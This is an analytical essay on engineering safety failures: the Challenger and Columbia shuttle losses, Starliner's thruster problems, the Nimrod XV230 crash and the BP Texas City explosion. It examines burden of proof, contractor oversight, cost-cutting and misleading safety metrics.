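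Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with sketches and photographs of soot, and gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Boisjoly recalled that Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision. When the call resumed, Thiokol acknowledged that the cold was a concern, called the data inconclusive and recommended launching.

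Lund told the commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He had noticed the reversal only days later. (Investigators heard a similar complaint about Starliner four decades afterwards.)

Nobody had tested a full joint at the forecast temperature. Marshall could cite two laboratory tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but these used a scaled test device instead of a real joint. Because Thiokol now had to prove the joint unsafe, the lack of full-joint test data favoured launching.

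Thiokol could not have met that standard even with excellent data. A joint with a 1 in 5 chance of failing is far too dangerous to fly, but no engineer can prove that it will fail, because it will probably work.

### The flights left off the graph

The people on the call discussed past flights. One graph plotted the number of damaged rings in the joints between segments against temperature. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the graph by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989). It had seven points, one for each flight with damage. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had the most damage, but a flight at 75°F came second, and the points formed a rough U. Some participants concluded that temperature made no difference.

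The graph omitted every flight without damage, because its makers thought those flights had nothing to add. It could therefore show how warm it had been when rings were damaged, but not how often rings were damaged at a given temperature. The Rogers Commission put the missing flights back:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

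One of the 20 warmer flights can't be counted because its boosters sank at sea, which leaves 23 flights, including the four coldest. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. Still, anyone with the flight records could have done this calculation by hand during the call.

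Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the risk using only data that NASA had before the launch. They used logistic regression to fit a curve relating the chance of damage to temperature. After accounting for the other steps needed for a disaster, they estimated at least a 13% probability of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature at which Challenger flew. Waiting for 60°F (16°C) would have lowered the estimate to 2%.

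The 13% estimate depends on extending the curve to 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight, so it could be far off. But the lack of experience at such temperatures was Thiokol's original reason for waiting. If the estimate was about right, Challenger had roughly an 87% chance of surviving this danger, and its survival would have looked like one more success.

### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

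Feynman compared the shuttle's record to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison describes the risk well, but players of the game know they are in danger. Vaughan concluded that the people at NASA and Thiokol, by contrast, had followed their rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe.

Most of the history of the joint supports her. Managers recorded the erosion, presented calculations about it and argued openly over them. Even after NASA officially ruled that the joint lacked a dependable backup, several managers thought it had one in all but the worst cases. Engineers shared some of this confidence. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, meaning those within past experience. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the poor backup seal was a critical matter but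 that it was safe to keep flying.

The evidence for a knowing gamble comes mainly from the evening before the launch. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly thought the managers were under great pressure to launch. But Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering, and Mason said Hardy's reaction had made little difference to him. Marshall's managers also failed to tell their superiors about the argument. Mulloy said he considered the matter settled and within his own level's authority, but the commission saw a tendency at Marshall to keep serious problems to itself.

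Nobody on the call had estimated the probability of an accident at 31°F, so the managers were not gambling in the ordinary sense, which requires some idea of the odds. Overruling a warning from experienced engineers was bad enough, but they seem to have done it because they thought the engineers had failed to make their case. Vaughan's explanation fits the years of approvals better than gambling does, and the commission's finding about the customer helps explain why Thiokol's managers gave way so quickly. Feynman left open whether NASA's leaders believed their figure of 1 in 100,000. He wrote that they may have been trying to secure funds from Congress, or may have been astonishingly out of touch with their own engineers.

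Penalties might deter people from knowingly taking a risk, as might taking the decision away from anyone who has to please a customer. Neither would have helped a manager who trusted a graph that left out 16 flights. To prevent sincere mistakes, an organisation needs different rules about evidence. It could treat any damage the design did not allow for as a failure until someone explains it, set the limits before a flight so that nobody can loosen them afterwards, and require someone outside the project to examine the whole record.

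NASA employed people to do this last task. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned them. Nobody had invited a safety, reliability or quality specialist to the teleconference, and none sat on the team that managed the countdown. Marshall had cut its safety staff as flights increased, and placed them under the director who oversaw hardware development. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

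Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality, admitted that his office had the data on the damaged seals, but nobody had assembled it properly. When the data is put together, he said, it "just jumps off the page at you". More staff might not have been enough, since they would still have worked for the people they were checking. NASA later tried to correct this weakness with an independent technical authority.

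The shuttle's flight software shows that NASA could maintain high standards under the same schedule. Feynman found that a separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, treated any error as serious, and traced its origin. He saw none of the gradual lowering of standards he had found in the boosters and the main engines. By 1986, however, managers had begun to suggest cutting back these tests, arguing that they were unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

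## Contracted-out engineering and tests that did not cover the danger: Columbia and Starliner

After the Challenger disaster, NASA added layers of inspection to the preparation of each shuttle flight. By 1991 some people thought the agency had overreacted and built a bloated safety programme, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the independent inquiry into the loss of a second shuttle. NASA set a goal of cutting the shuttle's costs by 3% to 5% a year for five years. Over the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power, while NASA as a whole lost 13%. The shuttle lost more partly because the White House budget office ruled in 1994 that any overspending on the International Space Station must come out of the human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme.

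NASA cut its own shuttle staff more deeply than its contractors cut theirs:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |

In 1993 there were seven contractor employees for each NASA employee on the programme, and by 2002 there were nine.

### From oversight to insight

In March 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". The committee thought the shuttle was about as safe as current technology could make it, so NASA could manage it with much less supervision. It recommended freezing the design, handing operations to a single company and shrinking the safety and quality departments "without reducing safety".

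NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton about the plan. He explained that separate teams of contractor and government engineers had always checked each other's work on the shuttle. This was expensive, but he considered it the main reason for the shuttle's success.

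Garcia was defending oversight, in which the customer's own engineers check the contractor's work. NASA was moving towards insight, in which the customer monitors the contractor through audits, data and reports. Insight is cheaper and avoids duplicate work, but engineers who only read reports gradually lose the practical knowledge they need to notice what a report leaves out.

In October 1996 NASA signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. Boeing bought Rockwell's half soon afterwards. The company took over many inspections that NASA employees had done, and much of the work of fitting the shuttle's parts together. NASA still decided when to launch, but much of its remaining role was to audit the company and obtain "technical insight" into its work. The company could earn performance fees only if it met safety conditions, and it kept 35%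 of any money it saved. By one estimate the contract saved NASA more than $1 billion in six years.

### A deadline and a known fault

By 2001 the space station was late and over budget, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. It promised to launch Node 2, a section of the station, on 19 February 2004. The date seemed realistic at first, but by late 2002 delays had used up the slack, and NASA would have needed to fly ten missions in less than 16 months to meet it. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date.

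Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure. Many of their staff disagreed, and the board sided with the staff. One worker suspected that the deadline affected decisions subconsciously, "even though you don't want it to".

The fault that destroyed Columbia was much older than the deadline. Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and pieces of it regularly broke off during launch. The original design rules allowed no such debris, because the shuttle's heat shield was so fragile that a thumbnail could mark it. But debris damaged the shuttle on every flight, and no crew had died from it. Managers came to accept the damage as a repair job between flights, as they had accepted Challenger's burned seals. They still accepted it after 1988, when debris knocked a tile off Atlantis. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate,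 which the mission's commander thought might have saved the shuttle from burning through.

The largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the tank was attached to the shuttle. In October 2002 a piece of about 240 cubic inches (4 litres) broke off and gouged one of the boosters. NASA had classified every earlier bipod loss it knew of as an anomaly, which meant someone had to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study. They set a due date after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

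The next mission had to bring a station crew home within their 180-day limit, and a delay would have threatened the Node 2 date. The board thought the schedule seemed to have influenced the decision, but also that managers had been conditioned over the years to see foam as harmless.

At the review before that mission, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam. The office had combined the left ramp with the right one, which had never been seen to lose foam, left out three known losses, and counted flights without usable photographs as flights without a loss. The board found seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with good pictures, or about 10%. NASA planned to fly twice before it received the study. The chance of losing foam on at least one of those flights was about 2% using the safety office's figure (1 − 0.99²) and 19% using the board's (1 − 0.9²).

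### The Crater calculation

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam from the bipod ramp hit its left wing at roughly 500 mph (800 km/h). Analysts saw the strike on film the next day but could not see what damage it had done. One camera that might have helped was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens. The board blamed cuts in budgets and camera crews for NASA's declining ability to film launches.

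Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance formed a team to assess the damage. For the heat-shield tiles they used Crater, a formula that estimates how deep a hole a piece of debris will make:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the debris's speed into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and T are the tile's strength and density, and 0.0195 is a constant derived from experiments.

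Those experiments had used small pieces of debris, since nobody believed that large ones could ever hit the shuttle:

| Property of the debris | Crater's tested or valid range | Columbia's foam, as analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

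The foam's speed and density were within the valid range, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, the depth Crater predicts is proportional to the diameter, so it predicted a hole three times as deep as one from a similar piece 2 inches across.

Experienced Boeing engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had done or supervised this kind of analysis until that month, when Boeing finished moving the work to Houston. The analyst there had formal training but had used Crater only twice, and he had reservations about applying it to such a large object. He did not consult the California engineers. The board said the Houston team made limited use of their experience partly because of contractual arrangements for the move.

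Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers did not believe this prediction, because Crater had usually overestimated the damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the tile's dense lower layer. They assumed that the foam had stopped at that layer. But nobody knew whether Crater would overestimate or underestimate the damage from such large debris.

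The team reasoned similarly about the front edge of the wing, which had panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles. A formula based on tests with small pieces of ice indicated that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees, and one of the team's 15 scenarios had the foam striking at 21 degrees. The team judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Some were uneasy about this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels. The foam had broken a hole in one of them.

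The engineers dismissed two alarming results because they thought their tools overestimated the danger, and they would presumably have accepted reassuring results for the same reason. If so, no result could have changed their conclusion, and the calculation could not help them tell whether the wing was safe or broken.

### The refused pictures

The team knew that its analysis was weak and wanted military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing. NASA's managers received three separate requests:

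- On 17 January the head of the group that analysed launch film asked a shuttle manager at Kennedy.
- On 21 January a United Space Alliance manager, passing on his employees' concerns, asked a NASA manager in Houston what it would take to get pictures.
- Later that day Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the damage team, emailed his superiors: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

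On the morning of 22 January NASA asked the military to prepare to take pictures, then cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images, and they said no. She never asked the engineers analysing the strike, and later said she had not known they wanted pictures.

The engineers heard that they had to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. They could not do this without knowing how bad the damage was, and they wanted the pictures to find that out. The board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the usual burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers had also faced before Challenger. Rocha wrote an email saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

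On 24 January, eight days before Columbia broke up, the team reported that it had found no threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain this finding was. A manager summarised the report aloud for Ham's group without showing the team's charts. Nobody asked a technical question, and the minutes did not mention the foam. Safety staff attended the meetings at every level, but the board found them passive.

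Ham's emails show that she worried about foam mainly as a problem for the next launch. She called NASA's reasoning for continuing to fly after October's foam loss "lousy". When she asked whether foam was too light to endanger the shuttle, a senior NASA manager replied that a catastrophe could not be ruled out. A tile expert had reassured her, but he was not an expert on the carbon panels. She also believed that nothing could be done about serious damage, but the board described a rescue by another shuttle and a repair in orbit that might have saved the crew.

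Contracting out only partly explains what went wrong with Columbia. NASA had accepted foam losses since the 1980s, and the contract for the fuel tank never passed to United Space Alliance. Contractors' engineers were among those who asked for pictures, while managers from both NASA and United Space Alliance said the pictures weren't needed. Cost-cutting most clearly harmed the evidence, through the neglected cameras and perhaps the inexperienced analyst. The board recommended an independent technical authority so that engineers outside the programme could control its technical requirements.

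### Starliner's thrusters

After the shuttle retired, NASA paid Boeing and SpaceX to develop spacecraft to carry its astronauts to the space station. It planned to buy flights as a service and supervise the companies lightly. SpaceX began regular flights in 2020, but Boeing's Starliner did not carry a crew until June 2024.

By then there had been several warnings about Starliner's thrusters, the small engines that steer it. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), which quotes NASA's investigation at length, tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification tests had covered. On that uncrewed flight, in December 2019, a clock error made the thrusters fire too often, and ten shut down. Three failed on the second uncrewed flight, in May 2022.

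In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to staff, NASA's administrator wrote that investigators of these flights had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly", and had sometimes got the immediate cause wrong. NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the overheating problem. Like the Crater tests, Starliner's qualification tests did not cover the conditions that mattered.

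On 6 June 2024, five of Starliner's thrusters failed as Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams approached the station. The spacecraft could no longer move forward and had trouble controlling its direction. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked.

NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and released the 312-page report a year later. The investigators drew on 66 interviews for their account of the organisation, and identified three root causes:

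- NASA's hands-off approach left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to certify it with confidence.
- Boeing's weak systems engineering allowed the thrusters to operate outside their qualification limits.
- NASA's wish to have two companies that could carry astronauts led it to accept more risk.

When NASA released the report, engineers were still looking for the technical root cause of the thruster failures.

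The Starliner programme showed signs of schedule pressure. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, launch was planned within the next six months, because managers kept postponing it a little at a time. Isaacman counted more than 30 scheduled launch attempts. He reported that witnesses commonly thought the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

Concern for the programme's reputation also affected how NASA recorded the failure. NASA must declare its most serious class of mishap when damage exceeds $2 million. Isaacman put the cost of Starliner's failures at 100 times that threshold, or about $200 million, but NASA did not declare a mishap until February 2026.

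### Who had to prove what in the summer of 2024

Wilmore and Williams were safe aboard the station, and NASA had to decide whether to bring them home on Starliner. After months of tests, NASA sent Starliner back empty, and the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

Accounts of how NASA reached this decision differ. In its annual report of early 2025, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel praised NASA for demanding proof that Starliner was safe. A year later, the investigators reported that some interviewees felt that NASA had to show it was unsafe. Some also thought that forceful people at NASA and Boeing had lobbied for the spacecraft instead of analysing the data objectively. One said that arguing against them felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings.

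Both accounts could be true. The panel may have judged the standard that senior officials finally applied, while the interviewees described the earlier arguments. The Space Review does not report how many interviewees felt they had to prove danger, and people who had argued against Boeing might remember those meetings more bitterly than others did. Still, the investigators' finding is serious, because NASA had twice lost a crew after its engineers found themselves having to prove danger.

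The cautious side won despite such strong pressure, most likely because NASA had another way to bring the crew home. Leaving them on the station for months was expensive and embarrassing, but NASA did not have to choose between using Starliner and stranding them. Although the wish for two providers had added to the pressure to use Starliner, NASA could refuse because it had a second provider.

NASA also had time. Starliner's engineers had a summer to test thrusters on the ground, whereas Thiokol's managers had to decide about Challenger in one evening. The astronauts pressed for more data and testing. The failure had been observed during docking, so nobody could dismiss it as the result of an overly conservative model. The same programme had accepted the risk before the launch, when the danger was still only a prediction and waiting would have meant another postponement.

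Starliner landed successfully in September 2024, but another thruster failed on the way down, this time in the crew capsule, leaving only one to control movement in that direction. The investigators concluded that if that one had failed too, any crew on board would have died. The successful landing therefore does not show that NASA was too cautious.

### Is commercial contracting to blame?

SpaceX developed its spacecraft under the same programme, with the same light supervision. By February 2026 it had launched 12 regular crews to the station for NASA without losing anyone. If buying flights as a service made spacecraft dangerous, SpaceX's should have had trouble similar to Starliner's. On this view, the fault lies with Boeing's engineering and NASA's decisions rather than the type of contract.

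NASA's own conduct supports this argument. It knew before the first flight that the thrusters might overheat, and it had seen thrusters fail on both uncrewed flights. More inspectors might have learned more, but NASA did not act on what it already knew, and closer government supervision had not prevented the Challenger disaster either.

SpaceX's record is weaker evidence than it looks, however. By the calculation used earlier for the shuttle, 12 launches without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 22%. SpaceX has flown other missions, so the true limit is probably lower. More importantly, how well light supervision works can depend on how thoroughly the company tests, which is difficult for the customer to judge. Isaacman wrote that NASA's approach left it without the knowledge to judge this for Starliner, and that NASA had applied insight and oversight inconsistently.

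Two companies are too few to separate the effect of the contract from the quality of the contractor. Still, the Starliner case shows that a customer can keep the legal power to refuse a spacecraft while losing some of the expertise it needs to use that power well.

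## Cost targets, lost technical posts and the wrong measures: Nimrod and BP

Like NASA, Britain's Ministry of Defence spent years handing engineering work to contractors and cutting the staff who could check it. On 2 September 2006 one of its Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage that was burning, and it had no fire-suppression system. The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first alarm.

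Quite possibly, nothing on the aircraft had broken. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, fuel most likely overflowed through a valve and met a hot-air pipe, with both parts working as designed. Engineers could have found this danger by studying the design, and the ministry had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before.

### A target of 20%

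In July 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety reported on the nearly 30-year-old Nimrods. The team found low staffing, declining experience and poor morale in a force that was always trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot". It said the force needed highly attentive management, because funding was shrinking while demands were stable or growing. The concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the later inquiry, heard many of the same complaints when he visited the Nimrods' base at RAF Kinloss in 2008.

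Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review*, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, covers the intervening years. In April 2000 the ministry merged the supply and maintenance commands of the army, navy and air force into one Defence Logistics Organisation. Its first chief, General Sir Sam Cowan, told the 43,000 staff that they would cut the cost of their output by 20%, or £1.86 billion, by 2005. This came on top of a 3% cut in the defence budget over three years and an assumed efficiency gain of 3% a year for four years. The ministry deducted the expected savings from each budget at the start of the year, so a department that fell behind on them ran short of cash.

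Cowan told the inquiry that the figure of 20% came "entirely from me" and could have been 15% or 25%. He had not assessed how the whole target might affect safety, because he expected his staff to assess each proposal separately. By mid-2002 they had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives under way. Separate assessments can all be sound without any of them covering the combined effect, which was Rasmussen's point about the Zeebrugge ferry. British nuclear sites had been required since April 2000 to assess how a reorganisation might affect safety. The ministry did not adopt a similar rule until 2006.

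Cowan maintained that the 20% target was an aspiration, to be reached through better ways of working rather than crude cuts. There was waste to remove, and Haddon-Cave agreed that it made little sense for three services to run separate supply chains. But he did not accept that staff had experienced the target that way. One former project leader told him, "It was a heinous crime to go above your resource totals."

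Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, a career helicopter pilot, took over in September 2002. Nearly half the time had gone, and the organisation had achieved only about a quarter of the saving. British forces were already in Afghanistan and would invade Iraq six months later, yet Pledger sped up the programme. He told the inquiry he had "no idea" whether the target was achievable, but felt he should "salute smartly and get on with it". His business plan for 2003 listed 12 top-level risks, none of which concerned safety or airworthiness. According to the organisation's own safety report that year, some modifications to improve airworthiness had not gone ahead for lack of money.

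### The people who used to check

Over the same period the ministry dismantled much of the system that had kept watch on its aircraft:

| Date | What the ministry removed or weakened | What it had provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | The post of Chief Engineer of the RAF | One senior engineer who answered for the airworthiness of every RAF aircraft |
| After 2000 | Full airworthiness audits, and formal reviews of each aircraft type | Five full-time auditors, and hearings at which officers defended their aircraft before the chief engineer |
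| 2000–2004 | The rank of the person chairing the airworthiness group for fixed-wing aircraft | The chief engineer's attention; by June 2004 the chairman was a pilot with no engineering background |
| 2002 | The Inspectorate of Flight Safety | Independent inspections, including the one behind the 1998 warning |
| 2004 | Technical support staff who worked only on aircraft | Analysis of defect records and maintenance trends |
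| About 2005 | An engineering office at the RAF's Strike Command | Audits of air bases and analysis of incidents |
| April 2005 | A tier of senior officers between project leaders and the head of logistics | Supervision by someone close enough to know the work |

The old audits had worked because the auditors reported directly to the officer who had delegated the authority they were checking. A former engineering officer recalled that in the reviews of each aircraft type "you would get skinned alive" if you did not know exactly what was happening to your fleet. Some people at the ministry came to see the audits as a burden that added no value, and the audits did not properly return until late 2005.

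The ministry replaced this system with about 100 project teams. Each team's leader was responsible for keeping a type of aircraft or equipment in service, on budget and safe. Group Captain George Baber led the Nimrod team. He also chose to act as its project engineer, which the rules allowed, although the project engineer was supposed to defend safety against the demands of delivery. In the 1990s, if a non-engineer filled a post in the chain of engineering management, qualified engineers had to fill the posts above and below it. Between 2002 and 2005 Baber reported in turn to a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot. The November 2003 letter delegating authority to him put great emphasis on the change programme and covered airworthiness in the last of its 31 paragraphs.

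In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) later called this a "triumph of generalists over specialists". He admitted in the review that the effect of any one of these changes was difficult to identify, but he had no doubt about their combined effect.

*The validity of the Nimrod Review*, a critical web page, disputes his starting date. It traces the decline to a policy of January 1988 and argues that it continued throughout the 1990s under the chief engineers whom Haddon-Cave admired. If that is right, his golden age was worse than he thought, and the cuts of 2000 finished a process that earlier savings had begun.

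The hazard predated the 20% target, so the target cannot have created it. Hawker Siddeley fitted the hot pipe in about 1969. British Aerospace connected a cooling system to it in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. After 1998, the ministry lost its best chance of noticing the combined effect of these three changes.

### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

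That chance was the Nimrod's safety case. Regulations of September 2002 required one for every military aircraft, including those designed decades earlier. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, did the first two phases and Baber's team did the third, between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* gives the cost as £400,000.

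The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who compiled the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew.

Thirty years of flying was weak evidence of safety, both for the statistical reason that applied to the space shuttle and because the RAF had changed how it used the aircraft. The permanent refuelling equipment was about 17 years old when XV230 crashed, and the heavy use of Nimrods over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq was more recent. Most of the fleet's safe flights therefore gave little information about mid-air refuelling, which was when the fuel probably escaped.

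The fatal hazard was in a compartment at the bottom of the fuselage, beside a fuel tank. A duct carrying air at around 400°C ran through it, close to fuel pipes. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that Britain set up after the review, lists what the safety case's authors got wrong about this compartment:

- They credited it with a fire detection and suppression system, but it had neither.
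- They thought the duct was hot only while the engines were starting. In fact it supplied the air conditioning and was in routine use throughout a flight.
- They relied on insulation to keep the duct's surface cool. The insulation had gaps, some parts of the ducting had none, and some of it was in poor condition.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006 the Nimrods in service were leaking about once a fortnight.
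- They missed the valve just in front of the compartment, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could spill from it during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in again through joints.

The figure greatly understated how often leaks occurred. If it described a whole aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. Any mechanic at Kinloss could have corrected the figure, but BAE had not involved the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

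BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot duct, hazard H73, was in both groups. According to the review, BAE gave its customer the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The customer could have found out by reading the reports, but Baber's team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a conference of nuclear engineers that the final handover took place during a PowerPoint presentation.

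Baber's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and graded H73 as "tolerable". In November 2004, part of the same hot-air ducting had burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Managers treated the burst as an isolated event and did not ask what it meant for the safety case.

Auditors checked the Nimrod team twice in this period. In February 2004 they called its safety management system "comprehensive and robust". In September 2005 they praised the way it managed the data in its hazard log, the database in which it recorded each danger and what had been done about it. The auditors were checking that the team kept an orderly log. Judging whether the entries were true required engineers who knew the aircraft, and the ministry had far fewer of them than before.

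Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety", meaning documents and procedures that give an appearance of safety while the real hazards go unexamined. He thought such safety cases were worse than useless because they lulled people into believing that somebody had thought the hazards through. An engineer who reads that a compartment has a fire-suppression system has no reason to go and check. The full Nimrod safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site near Manchester.

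Haddon-Cave also thought that the task had been set up to produce a reassuring answer. People whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will collect evidence that it is. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the work became an archaeological exercise, in which staff dug up old design documents instead of making a fresh analysis. He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them much shorter, and have the services write their own with help from aircrew and mechanics.

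The Nimrod's analysts failed differently from Boeing's engineers, who had estimated how pilots would react to a fault, tested the estimate badly and believed it. The analysts had no real estimate for the Nimrod's hot duct, only a form with the grade filled in.

### Explained but not excused

Haddon-Cave concluded that the organisational pressures were a significant cause of the loss of XV230. Baber had been preoccupied with savings and reorganisation. Wing Commander Michael Eagles, who was responsible for the aircraft within Baber's team, had been preoccupied with negotiating support contracts. They left most of the safety case to a relatively junior safety manager. Haddon-Cave found that the pressures partly explained their failures, "whilst not excusing" them. He criticised ten people by name at the ministry, BAE and QinetiQ, including Cowan and Pledger for their part in the cuts.

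Baber seems to have cared about more than budgets. In December 2004, when officials were discussing whether to abolish the airworthiness group for fixed-wing aircraft, he successfully defended it in writing, arguing that airworthiness should have "primacy in all that we do". His superiors had good reason to think that he was running his team competently, and Haddon-Cave did not criticise them for supervising him too little. The ministry had designed the project teams to work without close supervision.

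It is harder to say how much the cuts explain. BAE and QinetiQ were not subject to Cowan's target, and their engineers made mistakes at least as bad as Baber's. They shared his assumption that an old aircraft was a safe one, which the cuts did not cause. Other project teams had the same target, but the review does not compare their safety cases with the Nimrod's in a way that would isolate the target's effect. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the cuts removed people who might have caught the mistakes. An RAF chief engineer of the old kind would probably have asked Baber to explain hazard H73 in front of a room full of engineers.

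BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage did disappear, and investigators inferred the source of the fuel. But the safety case would have been wrong about the compartment even if XV230 had landed safely. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the ministry apologised and accepted that it had failed in its duty.

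### Texas City: fewer injuries, more leaks

BP acquired its refinery at Texas City, near Houston, when it merged with the American oil company Amoco at the end of 1998. On 23 March 2005 operators there were restarting a unit that made components for petrol. They pumped liquid into a tower 170 feet (52 metres) tall that should have held only a few feet of it. The level gauge was wrongly calibrated and showed less than 10 feet, and falling, while the tower filled almost to the top. A separate alarm failed. The liquid overflowed into an old drum and erupted from its chimney, which opened straight into the air. The vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people working in and around temporary trailers nearby and injuring 180.

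The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found in its 2007 final report that BP had told its refineries in 1999 to cut fixed costs by 25% from the previous year. Texas City then reduced the number of operators at the control desk for this part of the plant from two to one, and later gave that operator a third unit to run. It also cut its central training staff from 28 to eight. In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut. The refinery's manager objected that the plant could not absorb it, and got less than half of the cut reversed.

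The chimney was an old hazard that remained in place through a series of budgets. Amoco's standards had called for replacing such equipment with a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely. In 1991 its planners proposed doing so, but the company did not fund it. In 1997 Amoco replaced the worn-out drum and chimney with new ones of the same type. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the unit to a flare, but managers chose a cheaper option. The chimney had eight serious releases between 1994 and 2004. Amoco made several of these decisions, and a good part of the decline in the refinery's spending also came before the merger, so the plant was already run down when BP made its cuts.

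BP disputed that cost-cutting had caused the accident and pointed out that it had raised maintenance spending in the years before it. The board replied that much of the increase had been spent on complying with environmental rules and on repairs after breakdowns and accidents.

BP's executives had reason to think the refinery was getting safer, because its injury rate was low and falling. But injury rates mostly count falls, cuts, strains and minor burns. Process safety, which means preventing rare but large releases, fires and explosions, depends on other things, such as working gauges and pipes that haven't corroded.

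A rough example shows how poorly injury rates measure the risk of a major accident. American companies report injuries per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for 100 people. A refinery with 2,000 workers and a rate of 1.5 has 30 injuries a year. Suppose it also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an explosion that would injure 180 people, and that neglect doubles the chance to 1 in 50. In any year without an explosion, the injury rate is still 1.5. If managers meanwhile prevent ten injuries from falls a year, the rate drops to 1.0 and the refinery appears a third safer, although an explosion has become twice as likely.

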